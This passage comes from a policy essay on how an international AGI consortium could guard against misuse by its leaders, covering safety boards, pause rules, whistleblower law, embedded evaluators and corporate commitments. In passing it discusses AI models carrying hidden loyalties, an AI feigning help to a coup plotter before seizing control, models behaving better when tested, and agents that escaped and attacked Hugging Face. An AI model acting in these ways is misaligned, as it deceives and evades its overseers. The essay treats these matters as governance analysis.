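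Detection may improve as well. Auditors could examine the training data, the code and the model's internal activity, and a hidden loyalty might require unusual training that leaves traces. But they would need full access and up-to-date AI of their own. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone brings three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. In that case, auditors using a four-month-old model would be the equivalent of three years behind.

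The second licensed developer suggested earlier could give auditors a more recent tool, and ministries would no longer depend on a single supplier.

### Whether a leader could remove the safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers to prohibit their models from helping with coups, and to train the models that do AI research to refuse to insert hidden loyalties. They also want outside groups to audit the models, and security measures to apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. They say governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. This last recommendation is an argument against having a consortium at all.

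Davidson and colleagues accept a real risk that anyone powerful enough to attempt a coup could remove the safeguards first. But they argue that a leader cannot remove some safeguards alone, that others become harder to remove once they work well, and that many leaders might never consider seizing power without an easy opportunity. The last point is a guess about psychology. The first is more useful to a consortium, whose director could not unlock the weights without keys from six governments.

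The whole argument also depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when the paper was written, so it is fair to doubt that a coup is imminent. An AGI consortium still has little reason to delay setting limits, because its purpose is to build such AI and its founders will find it easier to agree on limits beforehand.

Competition between developers might prevent the concentration of power needed to misuse the system. Davidson and colleagues found that four groups developed the most expensive models up to 2020, and more than twenty did after that. They still expect rising costs and faster AI research to reduce the number. If they are wrong, rival developers could check one another, unless the consortium has banned its rivals.

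A coup might also fail because the AI was only pretending to help. The plotter could win at first and then lose control to the AI, which would be no better for everyone else. None of these arguments includes a probability, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power.

### When staff must report

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, works out in detail how a single project could supervise its staff. She assumes the project would belong to the US government alone, and takes no position on whether it should exist. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and borrowed procedures from nuclear regulators, airlines and car factories.

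Technical teams would report to the leadership regularly, perhaps quarterly, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. They would also report each time "effective compute", the size of a training run adjusted for better methods, grew by a set factor. In the company policies she cites, the factor was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule would trigger six reports, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. A consortium could afford the strictest rule, since six reports cost little compared with a frontier training run.

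Urgent warnings would travel through a system modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. The 1979 version that Hastings-Woodhouse describes sent each message to all recipients at once.

Sending a warning to everyone at once also makes it harder to suppress. Suppose every report goes through one supervisor, who has a 30% chance of suppressing it. If each report instead went to three people who each independently had a 30% chance of suppressing it, all three would do so only 2.7% of the time. In CRITIC, however, only the National Security Agency could transmit messages. A consortium should let staff send warnings directly to officials in several countries, so that no single agency can block them.

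### Who appoints the safety board

Hastings-Woodhouse would give a board of civilian technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the project's riskiest steps. Her main model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. It has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Department of Energy must let the board into its plants and answer its recommendations, but the department can reject them. The board she proposes could make binding decisions, as the five commissioners who head the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can.

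A consortium has no president or senate to appoint such a board, so national science academies could nominate candidates, and the founders could appoint seven of them by the same vote they use to choose a director. Members would then not owe their seats to the director, whom they most need to watch, or to the one government that is the largest investor. Each member would serve a single fixed term, so none would need to please the founders to keep their seat.

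A limit on how many members share a nationality could replace the American limit on how many share a party. If five of the seven members had to approve each step and no country had more than two members, two members from the same country could neither approve nor block a step on their own. Citizens of the Five Eyes countries could still fill every seat, so the founders should limit them to four, one short of the number needed for approval.

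An act of Congress would make the American board's decisions binding. A consortium would need a treaty clause and a matching law in every country that hosts its computers to make it illegal for a site manager to start a run without the board's approval. The member states would still vote separately on whether they wanted the run.

Qualified people may be hard to find. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a distinguished record in machine learning is not enough, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had never heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A board that also oversees the leadership would need someone who has investigated fraud or corruption, since a good engineer may not recognise a false invoice or a frightened witness.

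### Four checkpoints

The board would vote at four points in a model's life, and approval would take a supermajority each time:

- before the main training begins
- after the main training, but before the further training that shapes the model's behaviour
- before staff use the model inside the project, for example to speed up research
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computers

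Before each step, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the step is acceptably safe. Because the team must make this case, the board can refuse without proving that the step is dangerous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly requires a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, according to Hastings-Woodhouse.

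Reactor designers can build such an estimate from tests of pumps, valves and pipes, but nobody can yet do the same for an advanced AI model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make convincing safety cases for them, and concludes that the project would then probably have to pause. Members who fear a rival will push the board to accept weaker arguments, and if it does, the safety case will no longer be good evidence that the model is safe.

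A safety case about loss of control can miss misuse. For example, a team might show convincingly that a model always obeys its authorised operator, when a director has quietly made himself the only authorised operator. The consortium should therefore also require evidence about people, including who can change the model's instructions and whether auditors have traced all its training data. This evidence matters most before the model is used internally, because a compromised model that helps to build its successors could compromise them too.

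### Pauses that anyone can start

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technical employee halt a training run immediately if they suspected serious danger. Senior staff would take turns as the one person designated to carry out the order, and would avoid contact with the model during their turn in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the warning credible, it would reach the board within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision on whether to restart.

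She compares this to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker who suspects a quality or safety fault can pull to stop the line while colleagues deal with it. A car worker can often point to a fault such as a loose bolt, but an AI researcher may have only a strange result that takes days to explain.

Keeping pauses short limits the time lost to mistakes. If each of a project's 1,000 technical staff wrongly stopped a run once every five years, the project would have 200 false alarms a year. Hour-long pauses would take up about 2% of the project's time, while week-long pauses would leave it hardly running at all. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore requires more senior approval the longer a pause continues.

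Saboteurs could still exploit the rule, so she considers letting staff only request a pause, with the audit or risk team quickly reviewing each request. She thinks it is more cautious to let staff pause immediately, because a dangerous model might act within minutes.

The rule is also weak when the danger comes from senior staff, because they could refuse to extend the pause. The designated person might also be a friend of the director. A consortium could have two people on duty from different countries and let either of them stop the run. If the complaint concerned the leadership, the founders should decide directly whether to extend the pause. Under the voting rules proposed earlier, three of them could already order a 14-day pause.

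### Which law protects a whistleblower

Some concerns are too complicated for a stop button. An employee might believe that the project's tests are badly designed, or that her manager is ignoring the results. For these cases Hastings-Woodhouse recommends something like the NRC's Differing Professional Opinions process, in which a three-person panel reviews a technical objection. Ideally its members know the subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal the decision. In Hastings-Woodhouse's version, a surrogate could also argue for the employee so that she stays anonymous.

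The panel must reach a decision, whereas some agencies' dissent channels only inform the leadership. But a formal process does not remove the fear of punishment. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it.

American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who suspects a hidden loyalty might not be able to prove that the danger is specific. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Congress would also have to settle whether the law covers dissent channels, a question no court has tested.

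In a consortium, it may be unclear whose law applies. If a Korean engineer working for an American contractor at a Canadian site reports her concerns to a Dutch auditor, four countries' laws might be relevant. The consortium might also be immune from national courts, as many international organisations are. The engineer might break American secrecy law by speaking to the auditor, and if she lost her job, she could also lose the right to stay in Canada.

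The treaty should name the people an employee may tell if she suspects misuse, such as the board, the auditors and every founding state's inspectors, and each founding state should change its secrecy laws to allow these disclosures. If she believes that all these people are compromised, she should be able to go to a designated committee in any founding state's parliament. If she loses her job for reporting, an independent tribunal should be able to restore her job and pay, and her visa should last until the tribunal has decided.

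A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why the list must be clear. The company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, staff who don't know what they may tell evaluators will probably tell them less.

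### Who audits secret work

Most US federal agencies have an inspector general, who can read their records, demand documents and hear from whistleblowers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the AGI project, because ordinary ones lack the technical knowledge. This inspector's audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked.

A separate team would estimate the risk at each checkpoint. Its members would have no say in whether to go ahead, which would make them less likely to adjust the numbers to fit the decision. If they put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, the board could accept that risk, but the project's managers could not change the estimate to 0.2%. In 1983 the US National Research Council, writing mainly about hazardous chemicals, recommended a clear distinction between estimating risks and managing them. It did not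 recommend separate staff for the two tasks, because they might communicate badly. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separate teams, and suggests weekly joint meetings to keep them talking.

Secret work creates a problem that a purely American project would not have. For example, the CIA might supply intelligence to help train a model and insist that only Americans audit the work. Japanese and German auditors would then have to trust the government that had most to gain from a biased model. The treaty could let members hide their intelligence sources, but not the material used to train or instruct a shared model. Auditors from at least two other founders should be able to see all of that material. A member that refused to show it could use its own, separate tools.

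### Which of these measures work against leaders

Hastings-Woodhouse says that concentration of power is outside her report's scope, but she lists an "internal coup" among the crises the project should plan for and says the response might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Military intervention would be a poor option for a consortium because the nearest soldiers would belong to the host government, which the other founders also have reason to fear. It would be safer to use computers that stop running when their permission expires.

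Reports sent to several countries at once, outside audits, and a board vote before a model gets access to more systems would guard against a director as well as a careless engineer. But these measures fail if no person sees what the director is doing. A limit on how much AI may speed up the work may help most here. She proposes this limit because, if AI made research 30 times faster, people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it, so a team of 100 reviewers would have to grow to 3,000. But the limit would also slow the replacement of human staff, which the Reeves scenario depends on. The consortium could also extend its two-person rule to every change to the training code.

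The consortium's board should rule on who controls the model as well as on technical safety, but not on foreign policy. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine her board to technical safety and leave strategic questions to politicians, partly so that the board does not become too powerful itself, but a director could exploit that limit by calling his request for private access "strategic". Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests that a project might accept a higher risk of concentrated power than of irreversible loss of control. The consortium should not, because AI could keep a usurper in power for so long that his takeover would be irreversible too.

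### A director asks for a private copy

Suppose the director asks for a copy of the newest model that refuses nothing, keeps no records and runs on machines only he can use. He says he needs it for a confidential review of contracts. Davidson and colleagues expect leaders to justify such access by claiming that it would make them more productive or reduce legal risks. Under the rules proposed here, the request would go through these steps.

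| Step | Who can block it | How someone could bury it |
|---|---|---|
| 9.00: the access system logs the request | The system, if the request lacks the required signatures | The director gives the order by phone |
| 9.01: the log entry goes to the auditors, the risk team and inspectors in three countries | Any inspector can ask for a hold | An assistant labels it "routine maintenance" |
| 10.00: the head of safety and a foreign inspector review it | Either of them | They approve a "temporary" exception, and nobody ends it |
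| 11.00: two engineers from different countries receive the order | Either can refuse or report it | The director picks two people whose careers depend on him |
| Wednesday: auditors compare the log with the machines' own records | The chief auditor can freeze the account | The director declares the records classified |
| Friday: the board votes | Any three of its seven members | The chairman leaves it off the agenda |

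Orders given by phone are the most dangerous because they leave no record for inspectors to read. Chips that load only approved software would help, because an engineer who obeyed such an order could not start an unapproved copy of the system. Inspectors should receive every request to weaken the system's refusals or logging, however it is labelled, and each exception should expire automatically. The chief auditor or any two board members should be able to put a matter on the board's agenda.

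If the director really did want to review contracts, he would lose three days and get an ordinary account that kept confidential records. If not, the board would refuse, suspend his access and inform all nine founders. It could not dismiss him, because only the member governments can do that.

The procedure still depends on people being willing to embarrass their boss. An inspector who has blocked ten harmless requests might hesitate to block the next one, especially if the director has complained to her government. That government should therefore not be able to recall her while a case is open.

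### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to let outside inspectors work inside their offices. Before that, evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst dangers, which can arise while a company is still using a model internally. Testing a model also cannot show whether the company monitors all its uses or responds properly to warnings.

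On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, at the end of the month, six technology companies made a voluntary promise at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies also run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to such arrangements, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

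In October Anthropic gave similar access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders can examine information too sensitive to publish and share their conclusions with the public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike banks, which must admit their examiners by law, Anthropic granted the access voluntarily.

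OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the measures that control them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

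The terms differ considerably between the two companies.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Material about agreed claims, models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share what they would tell a colleague, with a few exceptions | Only staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can remove narrow categories of information | Apollo publishes its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence shown |

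*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo, one of the evaluators, can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. These terms could work for a dispute about test results, but they would work badly if an employee accused the chief executive, because the company he runs would decide whether to confirm her account.

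It is too early to judge the results, because Apollo's four months cannot end before mid-March 2027 and Transluce's six weeks cannot end before late December. METR showed what an outside investigation can find when it examined OpenAI's Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another non-profit. But Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results are much of a guide to situations outside the test.

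None of the announced assessments seems to focus on misuse by the company's leaders. OpenAI describes Apollo's task as finding out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model secretly loyal to one executive would be following a developer's intentions, though not ones the company had approved. Apollo might notice the deception anyway, but a consortium should ask its evaluators to look directly for hidden loyalties and to examine the leaders' own accounts.

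A consortium could also give its evaluators a legal right to enter, choose whom they interview and report to every founder. The treaty could set aside money for them so that the director could not cut their budget. Even 0.1% of a $1 trillion project would be $1 billion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if its findings don't affect decisions. The consortium could therefore forbid the board to approve a checkpoint until it has answered the evaluators' objections in writing.

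## Keeping the rules from being repealed or ignored

A safety board or outside evaluator has power only while the rules grant it, and later leaders may want to remove that power. They could repeal the rules by a valid vote, or leave them in place and stop following them. AI companies have tried several ways of binding their future leaders, and the results are the best evidence a consortium has on how to prevent this.

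### Six ways to bind future leaders

The simplest method is a promise in a public charter. The founders could also put the developer under a nonprofit parent or a trust whose members appoint the developer's directors. A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, however few ordinary shares it owns. Britain holds one in the engine maker Rolls-Royce, mainly to keep the company out of foreign control. Statutes and treaties bind the developer from outside.

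| Method | Who can change it | Who can sue | Under commercial or military pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter promise | The leaders who made it, or their successors | Usually nobody | The leaders can drop it or reinterpret it |
| Nonprofit parent | Its own board, within charity law | Mainly the state's attorney general | Investors can withhold money until the structure changes |
| Trust that appoints directors | The trustees, and sometimes a large majority of shareholders | Whoever the trust agreement names | The trustees can replace directors but cannot make staff stay |
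| Special share with a veto | Its holder, who can give it up | Its holder | The holder can block a sale if it dares to |
| Statute | The legislature | A regulator, and sometimes people who suffer harm | Companies must obey, but the government can repeal it or not enforce it |
| Treaty | The member states | Member states, if they have accepted a court | A strong state can withdraw or refuse to comply |

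Outsiders can rarely sue under any of these. Bostrom suggests that if an AGI company were a public benefit corporation, foreign governments could sue it in American courts for neglecting its public mission. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, they would have to own shares first. Shareholders who sue over the mission must together hold at least 2% of an unlisted company, or $10 billion of shares if the company is worth $500 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. Going public may increase the pressure for profit, but it also makes the company much easier to sue.

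### Promises to stop

In its charter, first published in 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise might one day apply to an AGI consortium, but OpenAI would decide whether the consortium shared its values and how likely it was to succeed. A chief executive who wanted to keep competing could therefore avoid the trigger by estimating the chance at 45%.

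The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves the promise out. Altman argues that OpenAI must be ready to change its positions as it learns, and gives the example of its worry about releasing GPT-2's weights, which he now considers misplaced. He also expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

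*OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. This may be overstated, because OpenAI agreed with California in 2025 to keep publishing its charter, which contains the promise to step aside, as the principles it follows. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, wants the company to confirm the promise and explain how it would carry it out.

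Anthropic changed a similar promise openly. Under its earlier safety policy, it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version it adopted in February 2026, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Its critics can reply that people most need the promise when the race is close.

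In Gans's model, described earlier, a well-meaning developer is unlikely to restrain its rivals by itself, so Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little. But its customers and staff now know that its restraint depends on its market position. A consortium with close rivals would also be tempted not to pause. Its members could at least let the safety board decide whether to pause, since the board has no sales to lose.

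### The five days when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour. The board had the legal power to do this. But Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Within five days Altman had returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

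Down To Earth's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* treats this as a victory of commercial interests over the board that was supposed to protect the mission. According to OpenAI, however, WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, found that trust between Altman and the old directors had broken down, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. The episode may therefore not show how a board would fare if it dismissed a chief executive over a clear danger, but it does show that directors who can dismiss a leader may still be unable to run the organisation without him.

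A consortium's director could also threaten to leave and take the staff. A ban on rival developers would remove most competing job offers, but the host government could still offer to employ the whole team. The founders should choose a deputy from another country in advance, cancel a dismissed director's access within the hour, and write contracts that stop engineers from moving straight to a member's national AI programme.

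### What OpenAI's nonprofit still controls

Investors also pressed for a new structure. In late 2024 they gave OpenAI $6.6 billion that would become debt unless it converted to a more conventional business, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. Part of SoftBank's $40 billion investment in April 2025 depended on a similar change, as *The OpenAI Governance Transition* explains.

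OpenAI first proposed to remove its business entirely from the nonprofit's oversight, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan, and Delaware's review took more than a year. In October 2025 they accepted a version that left the nonprofit in control. Officials with legal powers thus preserved part of a structure that OpenAI's leaders had been willing to give up.

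The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares in the new company, worth $130 billion at the time, according to KPBS (2025). Its control comes from a special class of shares, Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out its main powers:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself or give other shareholders a vote on directors.
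- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even of a model that is within the company's own risk limits.

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* defends this structure by pointing out that the foundation controls the business and that both have the same mission. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics Not For Private Gain, calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission.

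Yet the foundation's board can give up the Class N shares. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, which leaves time for a lawsuit but gives the attorney general no veto. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes under it. Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the agreement, so a member of the public who thought OpenAI had broken it would probably have to persuade the attorney general to sue.

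The foundation's directors could vote to give up the shares, and nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. If the foundation's board decides by simple majority, six of those nine could surrender its control even if both directors who are not on the company's board objected. Those two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who is not on the company's board.

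The foundation also has a financial stake in the company it oversees, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year. If delaying a model reduced the value of the stake by 1%, the foundation would lose almost $1.7 billion, about 40 times what it gave away. Its directors might honestly believe that the money would do more good than the delay. A consortium should give control to a body that owns no shares and whose budget does not depend on sales.

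The wording of the mission also matters, because the directors must follow it when they make decisions about safety. OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the next year's filing left out "safely". Mint's article calls this a significant shift. The programmer Simon Willison compared the filings and found that OpenAI had added the word only in 2022, so its removal is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke a founding promise than it first appears.

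There is some evidence that the safety committee works. Not For Private Gain cites Kolter's testimony that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. But its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that it has its own staff to oversee the company. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the committee knew about the agents' earlier escapes before they attacked Hugging Face.

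No court has decided whether OpenAI kept to its original mission. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued over this, but in 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long. A consortium's treaty should start the time limit for claims when a member discovers a breach, because a hidden change to a model might go unnoticed for years.

*OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. Not For Private Gain calls for a guarantee that the foundation's special shares and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a later sale.

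### The panel that was supposed to verify AGI

An important part of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once depended on whether AGI had arrived. In 2019 OpenAI planned to license only pre-AGI technology to Microsoft, so both companies needed to know what counted as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its later versions. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI reportedly meant systems able to earn OpenAI's earliest investors the maximum profit due to them, about $100 billion. A popular chatbot might eventually have met this definition while still being unable to do most human jobs.

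In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. According to Microsoft (2025), its exclusive rights would last until AGI, and its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Its right to use OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point or in 2030, whichever came first. The companies needed an independent panel because OpenAI had a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft had one to dispute it.

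The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed, but in April they rewrote the deal. Payments now continue until 2030 whatever progress OpenAI makes, and the licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement gives greater predictability as a reason for the change and does not mention the panel. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Quartz (2026) reports that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI.

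Two companies were entitled to drop a referee that neither wanted any more, but a consortium's panel would also have to protect people who did not sign the agreement. In MacAskill's plan, an expert committee may have to decide when AGI has arrived, which starts a five-year countdown to new permanent terms. The United States would have the most votes to lose in those talks, so it would have a good reason to say AGI was still some way off. If it could also get the committee abolished, it might do so just before an unwelcome ruling. The treaty should let any three founders ask the committee for a ruling, and forbid changes to the committee's membership or powers while a request is open.

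### A trust, and pressure from the armed forces

Anthropic relies on trustees who have no financial stake in the company. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they choose their own successors and hold special shares that let them appoint a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The company described the trust as an experiment, so it let a sufficiently large majority of shareholders correct mistakes by changing the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

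That override could protect Anthropic from incompetent or corrupt trustees, but shareholders could also use it to remove good trustees who had cost them too much money. The trust's main power also works slowly, because trustees can choose directors who care about safety but do not vote on each model or policy change. Under Anthropic's earlier safety policy, the board had to consult the trust before changing the policy but did not need its approval.

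Neither a trust nor a nonprofit can do much to resist a determined government. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its models. Desmarais reports that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon on 28 February. Some users boycotted ChatGPT in response. The deal reduced the effect of Anthropic's refusal on the Pentagon, though it does not show that OpenAI accepted the uses Anthropic had objected to.

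Bostrom proposes that the host government's leaders regularly and publicly reaffirm the company's independence, and that this commitment be written into laws and treaties where possible. A president who intended to break the commitment could still reaffirm it, but one who declined to do so would warn other countries. As a last resort, those countries could seize the company's data centres on their soil. They would gain much more from this if the centres held a usable copy of the model.

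### The White House accord and laws with penalties

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

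Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. This does not establish what Clayton could do to a company that broke its commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given more outside evaluators access, but they had promised to do so more than two weeks before the signing, so the accord can explain little of the change. Similar access for auditors at the other four companies would be better evidence of the accord's influence.

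On 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A company can challenge such a demand, but if it simply refuses, the commission can ask a court to enforce it. The accord may still be useful as a public standard that companies would be embarrassed to fail. An AGI consortium should expect no more from a similar document.

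Legal penalties can also make companies promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and with a European code of practice. OpenAI may face penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this framework. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which covers models that staff use internally and commits the company to working with outside testers. The newer framework mostly covers released models, and under it OpenAI only "may" ask outsiders for their views. A company's lawyers have good reason to leave out commitments the company might not keep. The consortium's treaty should therefore set minimum safeguards itself, because a director who wrote them would have the same reason to make them weak.

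Even a treaty may not restrain a member's own government. American courts generally follow a later act of Congress if it conflicts with an earlier treaty, so a future Congress could order American officials to disregard the consortium's limits. This would break international law, but the other founders could take the United States to an international court only if the United States had agreed to that court's jurisdiction.

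### Rules that are too easy or too hard to change

If members can change every rule easily, a majority can remove the protections as soon as they become inconvenient, but the consortium has to live with its founders' mistakes if nobody can change anything. For example, a permanent treaty ban on releasing any model as capable as GPT-2 would have looked prudent to some people in 2019, but today it would prohibit a lot of harmless software. By contrast, a permanent limit on outside training runs would protect less each year.

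MacAskill wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. His draft treaty classes every amendment as a major decision, whether it adjusts a number or abolishes a basic safeguard. If amendments did not also need the agreement of six founders, the United States might be able to rewrite the whole treaty by itself.

It would be better to protect rules according to what could go wrong if someone changed them. One possible division is the following.

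| Rule | Who can change it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The FLOP limit on outside training | Six founders; the safety board can tighten it for 90 days | It continues, with a review every year |
| A director's emergency powers | Six founders | They end after 30 days |
| The largest member's share of the votes | Six founders and two thirds of shares | It falls on dates set in the treaty |
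| Whom the model obeys, and how many keys unlock it | Eight founders, their legislatures and the safety board | It continues |
| The promise not to use the model against a non-member | The members and that non-member | It continues |

The last row has a basis in existing law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can give a country outside their treaty a right that they cannot revoke without that country's consent. Even a unanimous vote of the members then could not legally cancel Kenya's protection from the consortium's cyberattacks. If the members broke the law anyway, they could not claim to have followed their own procedures.

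### Expiry dates and planned renegotiation

Expiry dates suit powers better than protections. If a director's emergency powers end after 30 days, the director has to explain why they are still needed. But if a ban on mass surveillance ends after ten years, a government that wants surveillance only has to wait and then block the renewal. Some rules, such as a training limit, protect the public but also give the consortium power over its competitors. Members should have to review these rules regularly, but the rules should not expire automatically.

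Under MacAskill's draft, the members must renegotiate the whole treaty within five years of AGI's arrival, and by 2045 at the latest, even if AGI has not arrived by then. This lets them write the permanent rules after they have seen what the technology does. However, if AGI arrived in 2043, they would have only two years to renegotiate.

The draft has no provision for members failing to agree on permanent terms, though Intelsat's members finished theirs more than three years late. If the interim rules continued, the United States would keep 52% of the equity for as long as it could prolong the talks. If the treaty lapsed, every limit on the model would lapse too, which would benefit whichever government had the most computers. The founders could avoid both problems by writing fallback terms at the start that take effect on the deadline unless members agree on something else. These terms would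 include a lower American share of the votes.

Five years may also be far too long. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, the strongest member might no longer need the others by the time the talks ended. Members could meet after every frontier training run to decide whether the interim rules still made sense, and leave the full renegotiation for later.

### Making several separate bodies agree

The most important amendments should need the consent of several bodies that do not depend on the same people. Suppose each of three bodies has a 20% chance of accepting a harmful amendment and a 90% chance of accepting a good one. If they judge independently, all three accept the harmful one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% for a single body. They all accept the good one 73% of the time, so the consortium would lose about a quarter of its good amendments. That loss is too great for a training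 limit that needs regular adjustment, but perhaps acceptable for a rule about whom the model obeys.

Those percentages are invented, and the benefit disappears if one government can influence all three bodies. In Britain, the government usually controls a majority in the House of Commons, so a vote there adds less protection than one in a legislature that the government's opponents control. A safety board helps only if governments cannot dismiss its members. The founders could also require a second round of votes a year later. An election might change some of the people voting, and staff or journalists would have time to find out who wanted the amendment and why. Emergency restrictions should take effect without this delay, but could expire if the second vote failed.

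### When people stop following the rules

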